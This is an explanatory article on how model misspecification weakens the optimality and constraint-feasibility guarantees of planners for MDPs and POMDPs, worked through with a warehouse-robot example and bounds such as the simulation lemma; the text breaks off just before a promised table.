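# Planning with a wrong model: what happens to optimality and constraint guarantees in MDPs and POMDPs

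## What does a planner guarantee, and about which system?

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a series of decisions in which outcomes depend partly on chance and each choice changes the situation for the next one. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the decision-maker cannot see the state of the world directly. A planning algorithm takes such a model as input and returns a rule for acting, often with a proof that the rule achieves close to the most reward possible or keeps a quantity such as the number of collisions within a limit.

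The proof applies to the *nominal model* M̂ that the planner used to compute the rule. The rule is then used in a real process, such as a warehouse or a hospital, and this *true system* M differs from M̂. Any difference between the two is called *model misspecification*, or model mismatch. To see how much of the proof still holds for M, we first need to state exactly what was proved for M̂.

### States, policies and values

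*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the reward function R(s, a) gives the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. Both depend only on the current state and action. Because of this Markov property, the modeller must include in the state everything that matters for the future.

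A policy π is a rule that chooses an action from the state. Its value V_π(s) is the total reward that it earns on average from state s onward. Where a run has no fixed end, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward of each later step by one more γ, which keeps the sum finite; one can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the run stops after any given step. The value satisfies one linear equation per state:

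V_π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, π(s), s′) V_π(s′)

A policy's value in a state is the reward now plus the discounted average of the values of the possible next states. Replacing the policy's action with the best action gives the equation for the optimal value, and a policy that always picks that best action is optimal from every starting state. An unconstrained MDP of this kind always has a deterministic optimal policy. Values depend on T, so the same policy can have different values in M̂ and M.

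A POMDP adds a set of observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′. The agent now keeps a belief b, a probability distribution over the hidden states, and revises it after every step by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The denominator only makes the new probabilities add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four cells, the third of which is the goal. A robot can recognise the goal when it is there, but the other three cells look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a robot that runs into the end wall stays where it is. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to cells 1, 2 and 4, moves east and does not see the goal. Its belief becomes 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for those cells. After another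 move east, again without seeing the goal, it becomes 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Because the three cells look alike, the differences between their probabilities come entirely from the 0.9 in the model.

The belief sums up everything in the past that is relevant to the future, so any POMDP can be rewritten as a fully observed MDP whose states are the beliefs. Kara and Yüksel (2024) review this standard result in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*. A POMDP policy therefore maps beliefs, or the whole history of actions and observations, to actions.

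Planning and learning by trial differ in where T comes from. Kaelbling and colleagues pose the planning problem as finding optimal behaviour "given a complete and correct model of the world dynamics", and *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, by Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, also assumes a complete model of the environment. A planner can therefore compute its policy before acting. A reinforcement learning agent starts without T and improves its policy from the transitions and rewards it observes. The two overlap, because many learning systems fit a model to data and then plan with it, but their theorems can be about different systems. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, defines its cost limit on the true, unknown dynamics and proves that every policy selected during learning meets the limit with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the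 randomness of learning and model sampling. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, find that existing theory for POMDPs with constraints mainly covers planning with an explicitly known model.

### Three kinds of constraint

Suppose a robot carries parts across a warehouse, and every trip begins at a fork. The shortcut earns a reward of 10 but passes a loading bay, where the robot has probability p of meeting a hazard, such as a near-collision with a forklift. The detour earns 6 and has no hazard. Meeting the hazard does not change the reward. The nominal model has p = 0.10, and the operator requires the expected number of hazards per trip to be at most 0.05.

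A constrained MDP (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more cost functions and a limit on each. A constrained POMDP adds the same to a POMDP; *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines these limits as bounds on a policy's expected total cost from the initial belief. A policy is *feasible* if it satisfies all the constraints. Because its costs, like its values, depend on T, we have to say whether it is feasible in the nominal model or in the true system.

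Limits come in several mathematical forms. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven common ones, and for most purposes three are enough:

- An *expected-cost constraint* limits the average total cost over many runs, E[Σ c] ≤ d, and lets a bad run make up for itself with good ones.
- A *chance constraint* limits the probability that a bad event happens during a run, P(any unsafe state) ≤ δ, and takes no account of how often it happens within that run.
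- An *almost-sure constraint* requires that the bad event have probability zero, so that no number of good runs can pay for a bad one.

At the fork, the first two are equivalent because a trip has at most one hazard, so the expected number of hazards equals the probability of a hazard. The 0.05 can therefore be read either way. An almost-sure ban on hazards would rule out the shortcut and leave the robot with 6.

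In longer runs, a policy can satisfy a chance constraint but violate an expected-cost constraint with the same limit. Suppose one run in a hundred has ten unsafe steps and the other ninety-nine have none. The probability of any unsafe step is 0.01, well inside a chance limit of 0.05, but the expected number is 0.10, twice an expected-cost limit of 0.05. A policy that meets the expected-cost limit always meets the same chance limit, because the probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to relate the two formulations, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to construct a cost function. In a run of T + 1 steps, each unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe step costs −δ/(T + 1). The total is then the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so a policy that keeps the expected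 total at or below zero also keeps the probability of any unsafe step at or below δ. The argument is exact for undiscounted sums, but its converse fails, since a policy that keeps this probability at or below δ can still have an expected total above zero.

A CMDP can guarantee an upper bound on the probability of a violation if its cost counts unsafe steps, though this rules out some policies that the chance constraint would allow. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) objects that the CMDP framework bounds only expected costs and cannot guarantee such a bound. That objection is right for costs such as fuel or delay, but too strong for costs that count unsafe steps.

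Expected-cost and almost-sure constraints differ even more. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses a problem with a single decision state. The action "left" earns a reward, does one unit of damage and returns the agent to the same state, while "right" ends the episode. If the damage may never exceed one unit, the best policy goes left once and then right. This policy needs memory because the state looks the same before and after going left, so the paper adds the remaining damage budget to the state. If the constraint instead limits expected damage to one unit, an agent that tosses a fair coin at every step is also feasible and optimal, since it does one unit of damage on average and earns just as much. However, it exceeds one unit in a quarter of its episodes.

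### The linear program, and why the robot tosses a coin

For expected-cost constraints there is an exact method. The usual reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which Routledge describes as a unified approach to problems in which one controller has several objectives. The method changes the unknowns. Total reward and total cost are complicated functions of the policy, but they are plain weighted sums of the *occupancy measure* ρ(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give the resulting linear program. With their constraint turned round into an upper limit on cost, it reads:

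maximise Σ r(s, a) ρ(s, a)

subject to Σ c(s, a) ρ(s, a) ≤ d,

Σ_a ρ(s′, a) = β(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} T(s, a, s′) ρ(s, a) for every state s′,

and ρ(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here β(s′) is the probability that a run starts in s′. The equality means that visits to a state equal the starts there plus the transitions into it. The transition probabilities enter the problem through this equality. Once a solver has found the best ρ, the policy takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a) / Σ_a′ ρ(s, a′). For episodes of fixed length, *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) uses a version with a separate occupancy for every time step. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Total Expected Cost Criteria* treats undiscounted costs that add up until the run reaches a terminal state.

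At the fork the program shrinks to two unknowns, the probability x of the shortcut and the probability y of the detour. The expected number of hazards on the shortcut serves as its cost:

maximise 10x + 6y, subject to 0.10x ≤ 0.05, x + y = 1, and x, y ≥ 0.

The constraint limits x to at most 0.5, and reward increases with x, so the optimal policy takes the shortcut half the time and earns 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. The constraint is *binding*, meaning the policy meets it exactly.

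Only two policies at the fork are deterministic. Always taking the shortcut earns 10 but produces 0.10 hazards per trip, twice the limit. Always taking the detour earns 6 and produces no hazards. The mixture earns 2 more than the detour because it takes the shortcut as often as the limit allows.

A cost limit can make randomisation necessary because it changes the corners of the set of possible occupancy measures. Without the limit, this set is a polytope whose corners are deterministic policies, and a linear objective always reaches its maximum at a corner. The limit cuts through the polytope and creates new corners partway along the old edges, where each point is a mixture of the policies at the edge's two ends. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K constraints it is never necessary to randomise in more than K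 states. The result holds for long-run average rewards and costs, under a condition on how the states connect. With a single constraint, a fixed rotation can replace randomisation. For example, a robot whose limit applied to the long-run average could take the shortcut on one trip and the detour on the next.

A penalty cannot replace the limit here. Suppose the planner drops the constraint and subtracts a penalty of w for each expected hazard. The shortcut is then worth 10 − 0.10w and the detour 6. The best policy always takes the shortcut if w is below 40 and never takes it if w is above 40. At exactly 40 the two routes tie, so the penalised problem does not single out the even split. The value 40 is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, which is the rate at which the average reward rises as the limit is raised. Raising the limit by 0.01 would let the robot take the shortcut on 10 more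 trips in every hundred, raising the average reward per trip by 0.4.

Constrained problems are also peculiar in that the optimal policy depends on where runs start, a dependence Tercan and Ozay study in detail. Suppose half of all trips began beyond the fork, on a stretch without hazards, and the operator still averaged hazards over all trips. The robot could then take the shortcut every time it came to the fork, because 0.5 × 0.10 is again 0.05. The optimal action at the fork would change even though the fork itself had not. The starting distribution is therefore another part of a CMDP model that may be wrong.

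### Two certificates with one condition

A planner can issue two kinds of certificate with a policy. A *near-optimality certificate* is a claim that no permitted policy earns over ε more reward than this one. A *feasibility certificate* is a claim that the policy keeps its expected cost within d, or meets another kind of constraint the operator has set.

Value iteration, the textbook algorithm for unconstrained MDPs, shows how the first kind arises. It starts with a value of zero in every state and repeatedly applies the optimality equation to compute new values from the old. It stops when every state's value changes by less than ε between two rounds. According to Kaelbling and colleagues, the policy that acts greedily on the latest values then falls short of the optimum by less than 2εγ/(1 − γ) at any state. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.38.

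At the fork, we can write out both certificates by hand. A policy that takes the shortcut with probability x earns 6 + 4x = 6 + 40 × (0.10x), where 0.10x is the expected number of hazards. A feasible policy keeps that number at or below 0.05, so it earns at most 6 + 40 × 0.05 = 8. The half-and-half policy is feasible because its expected number of hazards is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, and it is optimal because it earns 8.

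Reward alone is a misleading score for policies that break the limit. A robot that takes the shortcut on 60 per cent of trips earns 8.4, more than the best policy that respects the limit. Tercan and Ozay therefore score a policy by a pair (δ, ε), where δ is the amount by which it exceeds the limit and ε is how far its reward falls short of the best available under a limit relaxed by δ. The 60 per cent policy scores (0.01, 0) because it exceeds the hazard limit by 0.01 and earns the best reward available under a limit relaxed by that amount.

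Every step in these arguments used the modelled 0.10. With subscripts for the system in which one measures value V and expected cost C, the two certificates read:

if M = M̂, then V_M(best feasible policy) − V_M(π) ≤ ε;

if M = M̂, then C_M(π) ≤ d.

Theorems in this field include the condition, though usually in passing. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) introduces the linear program as a method for the case in which the transition probabilities are known. A theorem can simply assume this, but in a warehouse it is a factual claim about a loading bay, and the only evidence available to the planner is whatever went into the model.

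### Solver error and model error

Planning algorithms also introduce errors of their own, which are easy to confuse with the effects of a wrong model. *Solver error* is the gap between the policy the algorithm returns and an exact solution for M̂. It arises because the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds, estimates averages from finitely many simulated runs, or replaces a continuous or unbounded space with a finite one. It is unavoidable for large problems. Zaccaria and colleagues note that planning in POMDPs is computationally intractable in general, even when the model is known.

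More computation shrinks this error, often at a rate known in advance. In value iteration, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the bound above from 0.38 to 0.038. In simulation, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. For the half-and-half robot, whose hazard rate is 0.05, the estimate of that rate has a standard error of about 0.002 after ten thousand simulated trips and about 0.0002 after a million.

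Zaccaria and colleagues study the third source, the finite stand-in for an unbounded space. Histories in a POMDP grow without end, so they keep only a window of the last *l* actions and *l* + 1 observations and treat each possible window as a state of an ordinary CMDP. They assume that each new action and observation multiplies the difference between two beliefs by at most 1 − κ. For policies that act on the window, the values and costs in the small model then differ from those in the original POMDP by at most 2(1 − κ)^*l*/(1 − γ)². If κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, with total costs between 0 and 10, a window of ten steps gives a bound of about 0.2, and a window of twenty gives about 0.0002. With two actions and two observations, however, the longer window raises the number of full windows from about two million to about two trillion. A policy that meets its cost limit in the small model may still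 exceed it in the original, so Zaccaria and colleagues plan with a limit that is stricter by the error bound.

When the original POMDP is itself the nominal model M̂, all of these computations reduce the error between an approximation and M̂. They do not reduce misspecification, which is the difference between M̂ and M. In the fork example, solver error is zero because two lines of arithmetic give the exact optimum. If a planner simulated a billion trips with p = 0.10, its estimate would still converge to 0.05 hazards per trip, whatever happened at the real loading bay.

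A model has a *parameter error* when its states, outcomes and dependencies are right but its probabilities or costs are wrong, as when the hazard probability at the loading bay is 0.12 and the model has 0.10. It has a *structural error* when it omits or misdescribes a state variable, an outcome or a dependency, as when hazards cluster around the forklift drivers' change of shift and the model has no clock. Which kind of error matters more depends partly on the constraint. In the work of Castellano and colleagues, the damage budget that an almost-sure constraint requires depends on which transition probabilities are above zero, but not on their exact values. A planner can therefore have every one of those probabilities wrong and still keep such a guarantee, as long as its model includes every possible outcome. An expected-cost limit that binds, like the one at the fork, does depend on the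 exact values.

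## How much reward can a wrong model cost?

At the fork, where hazards do not affect the reward, a robot with no hazard limit loses no reward if the true hazard probability is 0.12 instead of the modelled 0.10. In other problems, an even smaller error repeated at every step can make the planner lose half of the available reward. The loss depends on the size of the error, how far ahead the planner looks, and whether the error involves anything that affects reward.

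### The simulation lemma

The basic result is the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on efficient exploration. It bounds how much a fixed policy's value can differ between M and M̂. Both have the same states, actions and discount factor, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy's value can exceed 1/(1 − γ).

Two numbers measure the mismatch between the model and the true process. The reward error ε_R is the largest difference between the true and modelled expected immediate rewards over all states and actions. The transition error ε_T is the largest L1 distance between the true and modelled next-state distributions, again over all states and actions. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all next states. For example, hazard probabilities of 0.12 and 0.10 differ by 0.02 for "hazard" and by 0.02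 for "no hazard", so the L1 distance is 0.04. The maximum is 2, reached when the two distributions have no outcome in common.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, reproduce the standard proof. It writes the value equation once for each system, subtracts one from the other, and then adds and subtracts the term γ Σ T̂ V. For a policy's action in state s this gives

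V(s) − V̂(s) = (R − R̂) + γ Σ_s′ (T − T̂) V(s′) + γ Σ_s′ T̂ (V(s′) − V̂(s′)).

Let Δ be the largest value gap in any state. The reward term is at most ε_R. The term with V − V̂ is an average of value gaps multiplied by γ, so it is at most γΔ. In the term with T − T̂, the differences in probability sum to zero, so subtracting a constant from V changes nothing. All values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and subtracting the midpoint leaves numbers no larger than 1/(2(1 − γ)). This term is therefore at most γε_T/(2(1 − γ)), and

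Δ ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)) + γΔ.

Solving for Δ gives the lemma:

Δ ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

The transition error has a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² because it can occur at each of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and when probability goes to the wrong state, all the remaining reward can be lost, which is up to 1/(1 − γ).

With ε_R = 0 and ε_T = 0.02, the bound is 0.90 out of a possible 10 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 it is 99 out of a possible 100, which makes it almost uninformative. When γ is above about 0.9901, the bound exceeds the highest return any policy could achieve.

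### The tight bound

The lemma's bound is too large because its recursion adds another ε_T/2 of misplaced probability at every step, even when most of the probability is already misplaced. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two state distributions still overlap. The *overlap* is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities, and it equals 1 minus half the L1 distance between the distributions. For the two hazard probabilities, the overlap is 0.10 + 0.88 = 0.98.

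Suppose M and M̂ start in the same state and follow the same policy, so their overlap starts at 1. At each step, at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the probability they share moves to the same next states, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t. For ε_T = 0.02, this lower bound is 0.90 after ten steps and 0.37 after a hundred. Adding up the L1 errors from each step instead gives an upper bound of 0.02t on the L1 distance between the two state distributions. After more than a hundred steps, this bound exceeds 2, the largest possible L1 distance between two distributions.

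Where the distributions overlap, the expected rewards differ by at most ε_R. Elsewhere they can differ by at most 1. The expected rewards at step t thus differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε_R)(1 − ε_T/2)^t, and the discounted sum over all steps is

Δ ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

For ε_R = 0 and ε_T = 0.02, the two bounds compare as follows:

| γ | Highest possible value | Simulation lemma | Tight bound |
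|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The bound cannot be improved further without more assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a pair of MDPs that attains it exactly. The pair can be read as two models of a machine that either works or has failed for good. The machine earns 1 per step while it works and nothing afterwards. In M it never fails. In M̂ it earns 1 − ε_R per step while it works and fails with probability ε_T/2 per step. With the numbers above and γ = 0.99, its value is 100 in M and about 50.3 in M̂, a gap of 49.7.

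The transition error in the example acts like extra discounting. A discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a 1 per cent chance of stopping at each step, and the modelled failures add another 1 per cent. Together they act like a discount factor of 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, which halves the effective length of the run from 100 steps to about 50.

The older formula is still useful for small errors because it is the first-order Taylor expansion of the tight bound around ε_R = ε_T = 0. At γ = 0.9, the two differ by only about a tenth.

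### From one policy to the planner's choice

The lemma compares one policy in two systems, but a planner's user wants to compare two policies in one system. Let π* be the best policy in M and π̂ the best policy in M̂. The reward lost by executing π̂ in the true system is

V_M(π*) − V_M(π̂) = [V_M(π*) − V_M̂(π*)] + [V_M̂(π*) − V_M̂(π̂)] + [V_M̂(π̂) − V_M(π̂)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ is optimal in M̂. Each of the other brackets is the difference between a single policy's values in M and M̂, which is at most the bound just derived, B. The loss is therefore at most 2B. If the solver's policy is only within ε of optimal in M̂, the loss is at most 2B + ε. This bound replaces the near-optimality certificate, which held only if M = M̂. The argument also assumes that the planner could have chosen π*, which may not be true if a constraint rules out π* in M̂.

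The factor of two cannot simply be dropped, because a planner can lose more than the single-policy bound. Suppose it must choose between two machines that each earn 1 per step until they fail, and the model gives both a failure probability of 0.01. In fact machine A never fails and machine B fails with probability 0.02, so ε_T is again 0.02. The machines tie in the model, so the planner may pick B. At γ = 0.99, A is worth 100 and B about 33.6, so picking B loses 66.4, which is above the single-policy bound of 49.7 but below the doubled bound of 99.5. At γ = 0.9 the loss is 1.53 and the doubled bound is 1.65.

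### Errors that matter and errors that do not

Bounds based on ε_T are often pessimistic because they treat all misplaced probability as if it moved from the best possible future to the worst. A planner uses the transition probabilities only to average the values of the next states, so an error that leaves this average unchanged also leaves the value unchanged.

*Model approximation* (2024), a chapter of online notes on MDPs, builds its bounds on this fact. It states them for costs, but they hold equally for rewards. For a value function v, the *Bellman mismatch* is the largest value, over all states and actions, of

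|R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) v(s′) − R̂(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ T̂(s, a, s′) v(s′)|.

A policy's value gap is at most its one-step mismatch plus γ times the gap one step later, so the total gap is at most the mismatch divided by 1 − γ. For the policy that is optimal in the model, the loss in the true system is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the mismatch measured at the model's optimal value function V̂*, which the planner has already computed. A similar bound uses the true optimal values V*, but its factor is 2/(1 − γ)².

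At the fork, "hazard" and "no hazard" lead to the same reward, so the mismatch is zero even though ε_T is 0.04. The expected number of hazards still changes, which matters if there is a limit on it. In a longer problem, suppose γ = 0.9, ε_R = 0 and ε_T = 0.02, and the values of all possible next states lie between 9.5 and 10. An error can then shift at most 0.01 of the probability between states whose values differ by at most 0.5, so the mismatch is at most 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0045. The planner's loss is at most 0.09, compared with 1.65 from the doubled tight bound.

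Even this can be too pessimistic, because a wrong prediction need not lead to a wrong decision. Suppose a hazard on the shortcut wiped out the reward of 10. The shortcut would be worth 9 under the model's hazard probability of p = 0.10 and 8.8 under the true probability of p = 0.12. The detour is worth 6 in both cases, so the robot would still correctly choose the shortcut and lose no reward. The detour would become the better choice only if the hazard probability exceeded 0.4.

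An error in a single place can still greatly reduce the reward. Suppose a robot can search any one of 1,000 aisles for a part, and the model gives each aisle a success probability of 0.5. In fact one aisle always has the part, and the model is right about the other 999. Since the model rates all the aisles equally, the planner will almost certainly choose one that earns half of what the best one would. The model also doesn't help the robot find the exception. If the robot tries aisles in random order, it will go through about 500 on average before it reaches the right one, and it must search each aisle several times to tell a certain success from a lucky one.

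### How prediction errors compound

Many planners estimate values by running the model forward from the current state, using each predicted state as the input for the next prediction, and adding up the predicted rewards. A learned model that is accurate one step ahead from real states can still produce poor value estimates this way. After one mistake, its next input may be a state that is not in the training data and could never occur in the real system.

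*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) illustrates this with Shooter, a simplified video game in which a ship fires at three targets. The reward is -1 for each shot and 10 for each hit, or 20 if the hit is in the middle of the target. The model predicts each pixel of the next image from a small patch of the current one. If the patch around a pixel in the target is too small to include the bullet below it, the model can produce a malformed explosion that never occurs in the game. The correct reward for such an image is undefined. A reward function that is correct for every real image could still assign this one zero, and the planner would then assign no benefit to a shot that actually hits.

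A model's error can be measured by testing its next-step predictions from real states, as most training does, or from the states its own simulation produces, which Talvitie calls hallucinated states. A 2017 result shows that error measured from hallucinated states gives a tighter bound on the error in predicted value than error measured from real states. Comparing the full distributions of real and simulated states at each step gives a still tighter bound, but it is hard to train a model on that measure directly. The result assumes that the real system is deterministic and that the simulated actions do not depend on the state. In random systems, the advantage of the hallucinated measure can disappear.

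The result suggests running the model alongside the real system with the same actions, and training it to predict the next real state from its own, possibly wrong, current state. Talvitie applies the same idea to rewards by training the reward function on simulated states paired with the rewards that the real game gave at those moments. The corresponding bound depends only on the difference between the real and predicted rewards at each step. The simulated images can be wrong as long as the predicted rewards are correct, much as a transition error is harmless when the Bellman mismatch is zero.

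The planner evaluated each action with 50 random simulations of 20 steps, and Talvitie averaged the results over 50 trials. When the dynamics model was flawed, training the reward function on simulated states could greatly improve play. Planning could fail completely with reward functions trained only on real images, and even with a hand-written one that was correct for every real image. These results come from variants of one small game, but they show that a designer cannot always repair a model by making its parts accurate one at a time.

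### Why a shorter horizon can help

Errors compound less when the planner looks fewer steps ahead. For undiscounted runs of H steps, Lobel and Parr give the simulation lemma's bound as ε_R H + ε_T H(H − 1)/4. With ε_R = 0 and ε_T = 0.02, the bound is 0.45 for ten steps and 49.5 for a hundred. The tight version gives 0.44 and 36.6, which are about 4 per cent and 37 per cent of the highest possible reward.

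A lower discount factor can also stand in for failures that the model leaves out. Suppose a robot can collect a reward of 10 now or start a chain of twenty handovers that gives 20 at the end. In the model every handover succeeds, but in reality one in twenty fails and ends the run. With γ = 0.99 the chain is worth 16.4 in the model, so the planner chooses it, but its true value is only 5.9. A planner that used a discount factor of 0.95 would value the chain at 7.2 and correctly take the 10. If every handover did succeed, though, taking the 10 would forgo 6.4.

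The bounds make this trade-off explicit. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.99 but the planner uses a smaller one, g. The planner then undervalues later rewards, which can cost up to 100 − 1/(1 − g). The wrong model can cost up to twice the tight bound computed with g. For ε_R = 0 and ε_T = 0.02, these limits are:

| Effective horizon 1/(1 − g) | Limit on loss from undervaluing later rewards | Limit on loss from the wrong model | Total |
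|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 90 | 1.7 | 91.7 |
| 20 steps | 80 | 6.4 | 86.4 |
| 42 steps | 58 | 24.4 | 82.4 |
| 100 steps | 0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

The total is lowest at a horizon of about 42 steps. If ε_T were 0.2, the best horizon would be about 4 steps, and if it were 0.002, it would be the full 100. The totals are very high because the calculation assumes the present decision can affect every later reward. When its effects fade quickly, a short horizon loses much less reward than the table suggests.

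### When the state is continuous

The L1 distance is a poor measure of model error for a robot whose position is a real number. If a move takes the robot to exactly 1.000 metres and the model predicts exactly 1.001 metres, the two distributions have no outcome in common, so the transition error is 2, its maximum, although the prediction is off by only a millimetre.

The *Wasserstein distance* takes account of how far apart the outcomes are. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, which is one millimetre in this example. *Model approximation* uses it to bound the loss from planning as if the robot's movement had no random noise. The loss is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average size of the noise times the steepest slope of V̂*. With γ = 0.9, average noise of one millimetre and a V̂* that changes by at most 10 per metre, the bound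 is 0.18.

*Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2018) shows that whether a plan's performance approaches the optimum as the model approaches the true system depends on the type of convergence. Under *weak convergence*, the model's average of every bounded continuous function of the next state converges to the true average. *Setwise convergence* requires the same for every bounded measurable function, including functions with jumps. *Total variation convergence* requires the L1 distance between the model's next-state distribution and the true one to go to zero. When the controller sees the state, neither weak nor setwise convergence is enough by itself to guarantee that performance approaches the optimum.

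Their counterexample for weak convergence has a state between 0 and 2 that starts at 0, and a planner that minimises cost. In the true system, every action moves the state to 1. In the nth model, the plan's action moves it to 1 − 1/n and then keeps it there. Two of the three actions have zero cost when the state is at most 1, and the third always has a cost of 3. A plan that uses a zero-cost action at every state up to 1 − 1/n is optimal in the model. The model's state never reaches 1 under this plan, so the plan remains optimal there even if it prescribes the third action at 1. In the true system, the state moves to 1 after one step, and such a plan then incurs a cost of 3 at every later step instead of zero. This happens for every n, even though the model's predicted state is never more than 1/n from the true state and its predicted cost of zero equals the true optimum.

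The plan fails because it is optimal only from the given starting state. Kara and Yüksel prove that weak convergence is enough if the plan is optimal in the model from every starting state and some regularity conditions hold. Costs must be bounded and continuous, the set of actions compact, and convergence must hold even when the state and action vary slightly along the way. A planner that computes good actions only for the states it expects to reach does not meet the starting-state requirement. A similar theorem covers setwise convergence. In their setwise counterexample, where the plan is not optimal from every starting state, its limiting cost is 1.25 per step, compared with 0.5 for the best policy.

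A simpler sufficient condition is that the largest L1 distance over all states and actions goes to zero. The plan's excess cost is then at most 2Cγ/(1 − γ)² times that distance, where C is the largest absolute cost of a step. This bound requires taking the largest distance over all states and actions. In another of their examples, the L1 distance goes to zero for each fixed action but not for all actions at once. The predicted cost tends to 1.1 per step, although the best achievable cost is about 1.42. The plan happens to be optimal in the true system, so only the prediction is wrong.

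With finitely many states and actions, the different kinds of convergence are equivalent. Estimating each transition probability from observed frequencies therefore yields an optimal plan in the limit, provided the data cover every action in every state infinitely often. With continuous states, observed frequencies generally converge only weakly, but Kara and Yüksel note that suitable estimators can converge in total variation if the noise has a continuous density.

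All these results for continuous states rely on discounting or a finite horizon. Kara, Raginsky and Yüksel (2020), in *Robustness to Incorrect Models and Data-Driven Learning in Average-Cost Optimal Stochastic Control*, consider the long-run average cost, in which errors far in the future count as much as errors now. In their example, the true state stays at 0, while the state in the nth model drifts upward by 1/n per step. The cost of each step is the state's distance from 0, capped at 1. The true average cost is 0, but the model's is 1 for every n, because even with the slowest drift the state eventually passes 1 and stays above it. Kara and colleagues recover convergence under further conditions, such as uniform ergodicity, under which the system settles into the same long-run behaviour from every starting state at a uniform rate.

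## Why can a plan that meets its limit in the model exceed it in execution?

A wrong transition probability changes how often a policy visits each state, and so it shifts the policy's expected cost as well as its expected reward. If costs per step lie between 0 and 1, the proof of the simulation lemma carries over with costs in place of rewards, and a policy's costs in M and M̂ differ by at most the same bound B. A policy with C_M̂(π) ≤ d in the model therefore satisfies only

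C_M(π) ≤ d + B

in the true system. The near-optimality certificate lost 2B because it compares two policies, while a limit concerns only one. With ε_T = 0.02 and γ = 0.9, B is 0.83, so a policy with a proven cost of at most 1 in the model could cost up to 1.83 in execution.

At the fork, a robot that takes the shortcut with probability x causes xp hazards per trip on average, while the model predicts 0.10x, so the shift is x(p − 0.10). This is half the error in p for the half-and-half policy, and zero for a robot that always takes the detour, however wrong the model is about the loading bay.

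### Why a small excess matters more than a small loss

A policy that was meant to be within 0.1 of the optimum but turns out to be within 0.5 still has a near-optimality guarantee, though a weaker one. The operator's limit of 0.05 hazards per trip, chosen for reasons outside the model, is either met or exceeded, so a policy that causes 0.051 is infeasible. The operator could raise the limit to 0.051, but a policy planned with another wrong model could exceed that too.

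Learning a CMDP policy from samples takes more samples under *strict feasibility*, where the policy may not exceed the limit at all, than under *relaxed feasibility*, where it may exceed the limit by a small amount. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives an algorithm that needs about SAH³/ε² samples for relaxed feasibility, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps and ε the permitted loss of reward. An unconstrained MDP requires the same number. For strict feasibility the algorithm needs about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the amount by which the safest policy stays below the limit. Ignoring constants and logarithms, strict feasibility in a ten-step problem needs a hundred times as many samples as relaxed feasibility when ζ = 1, and ten thousand times as many when ζ = 0.1. For discounted problems, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity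 Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the extra samples.

The dependence on ζ comes from the reward lost by planning cautiously. To be sure of meeting a limit, a planner must aim slightly below it, and at the fork each reduction of 0.01 hazards per trip lowers the reward by 0.4. If the detour itself caused 0.04 hazards per trip, ζ would fall from 0.05 to 0.01 and the same reduction would lower the reward by 0.67. To lose at most ε of reward, the planner must therefore keep its margin below an amount roughly proportional to εζ, and its cost estimates must be accurate to that same order. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) sets its margin to εζ/32.

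### The same policy at different loading bays

The half-and-half policy is optimal when the hazard probability p is 0.10. The table shows the results of following it at loading bays with other values of p. Hazards do not affect the reward, so the policy earns 8 at every bay.

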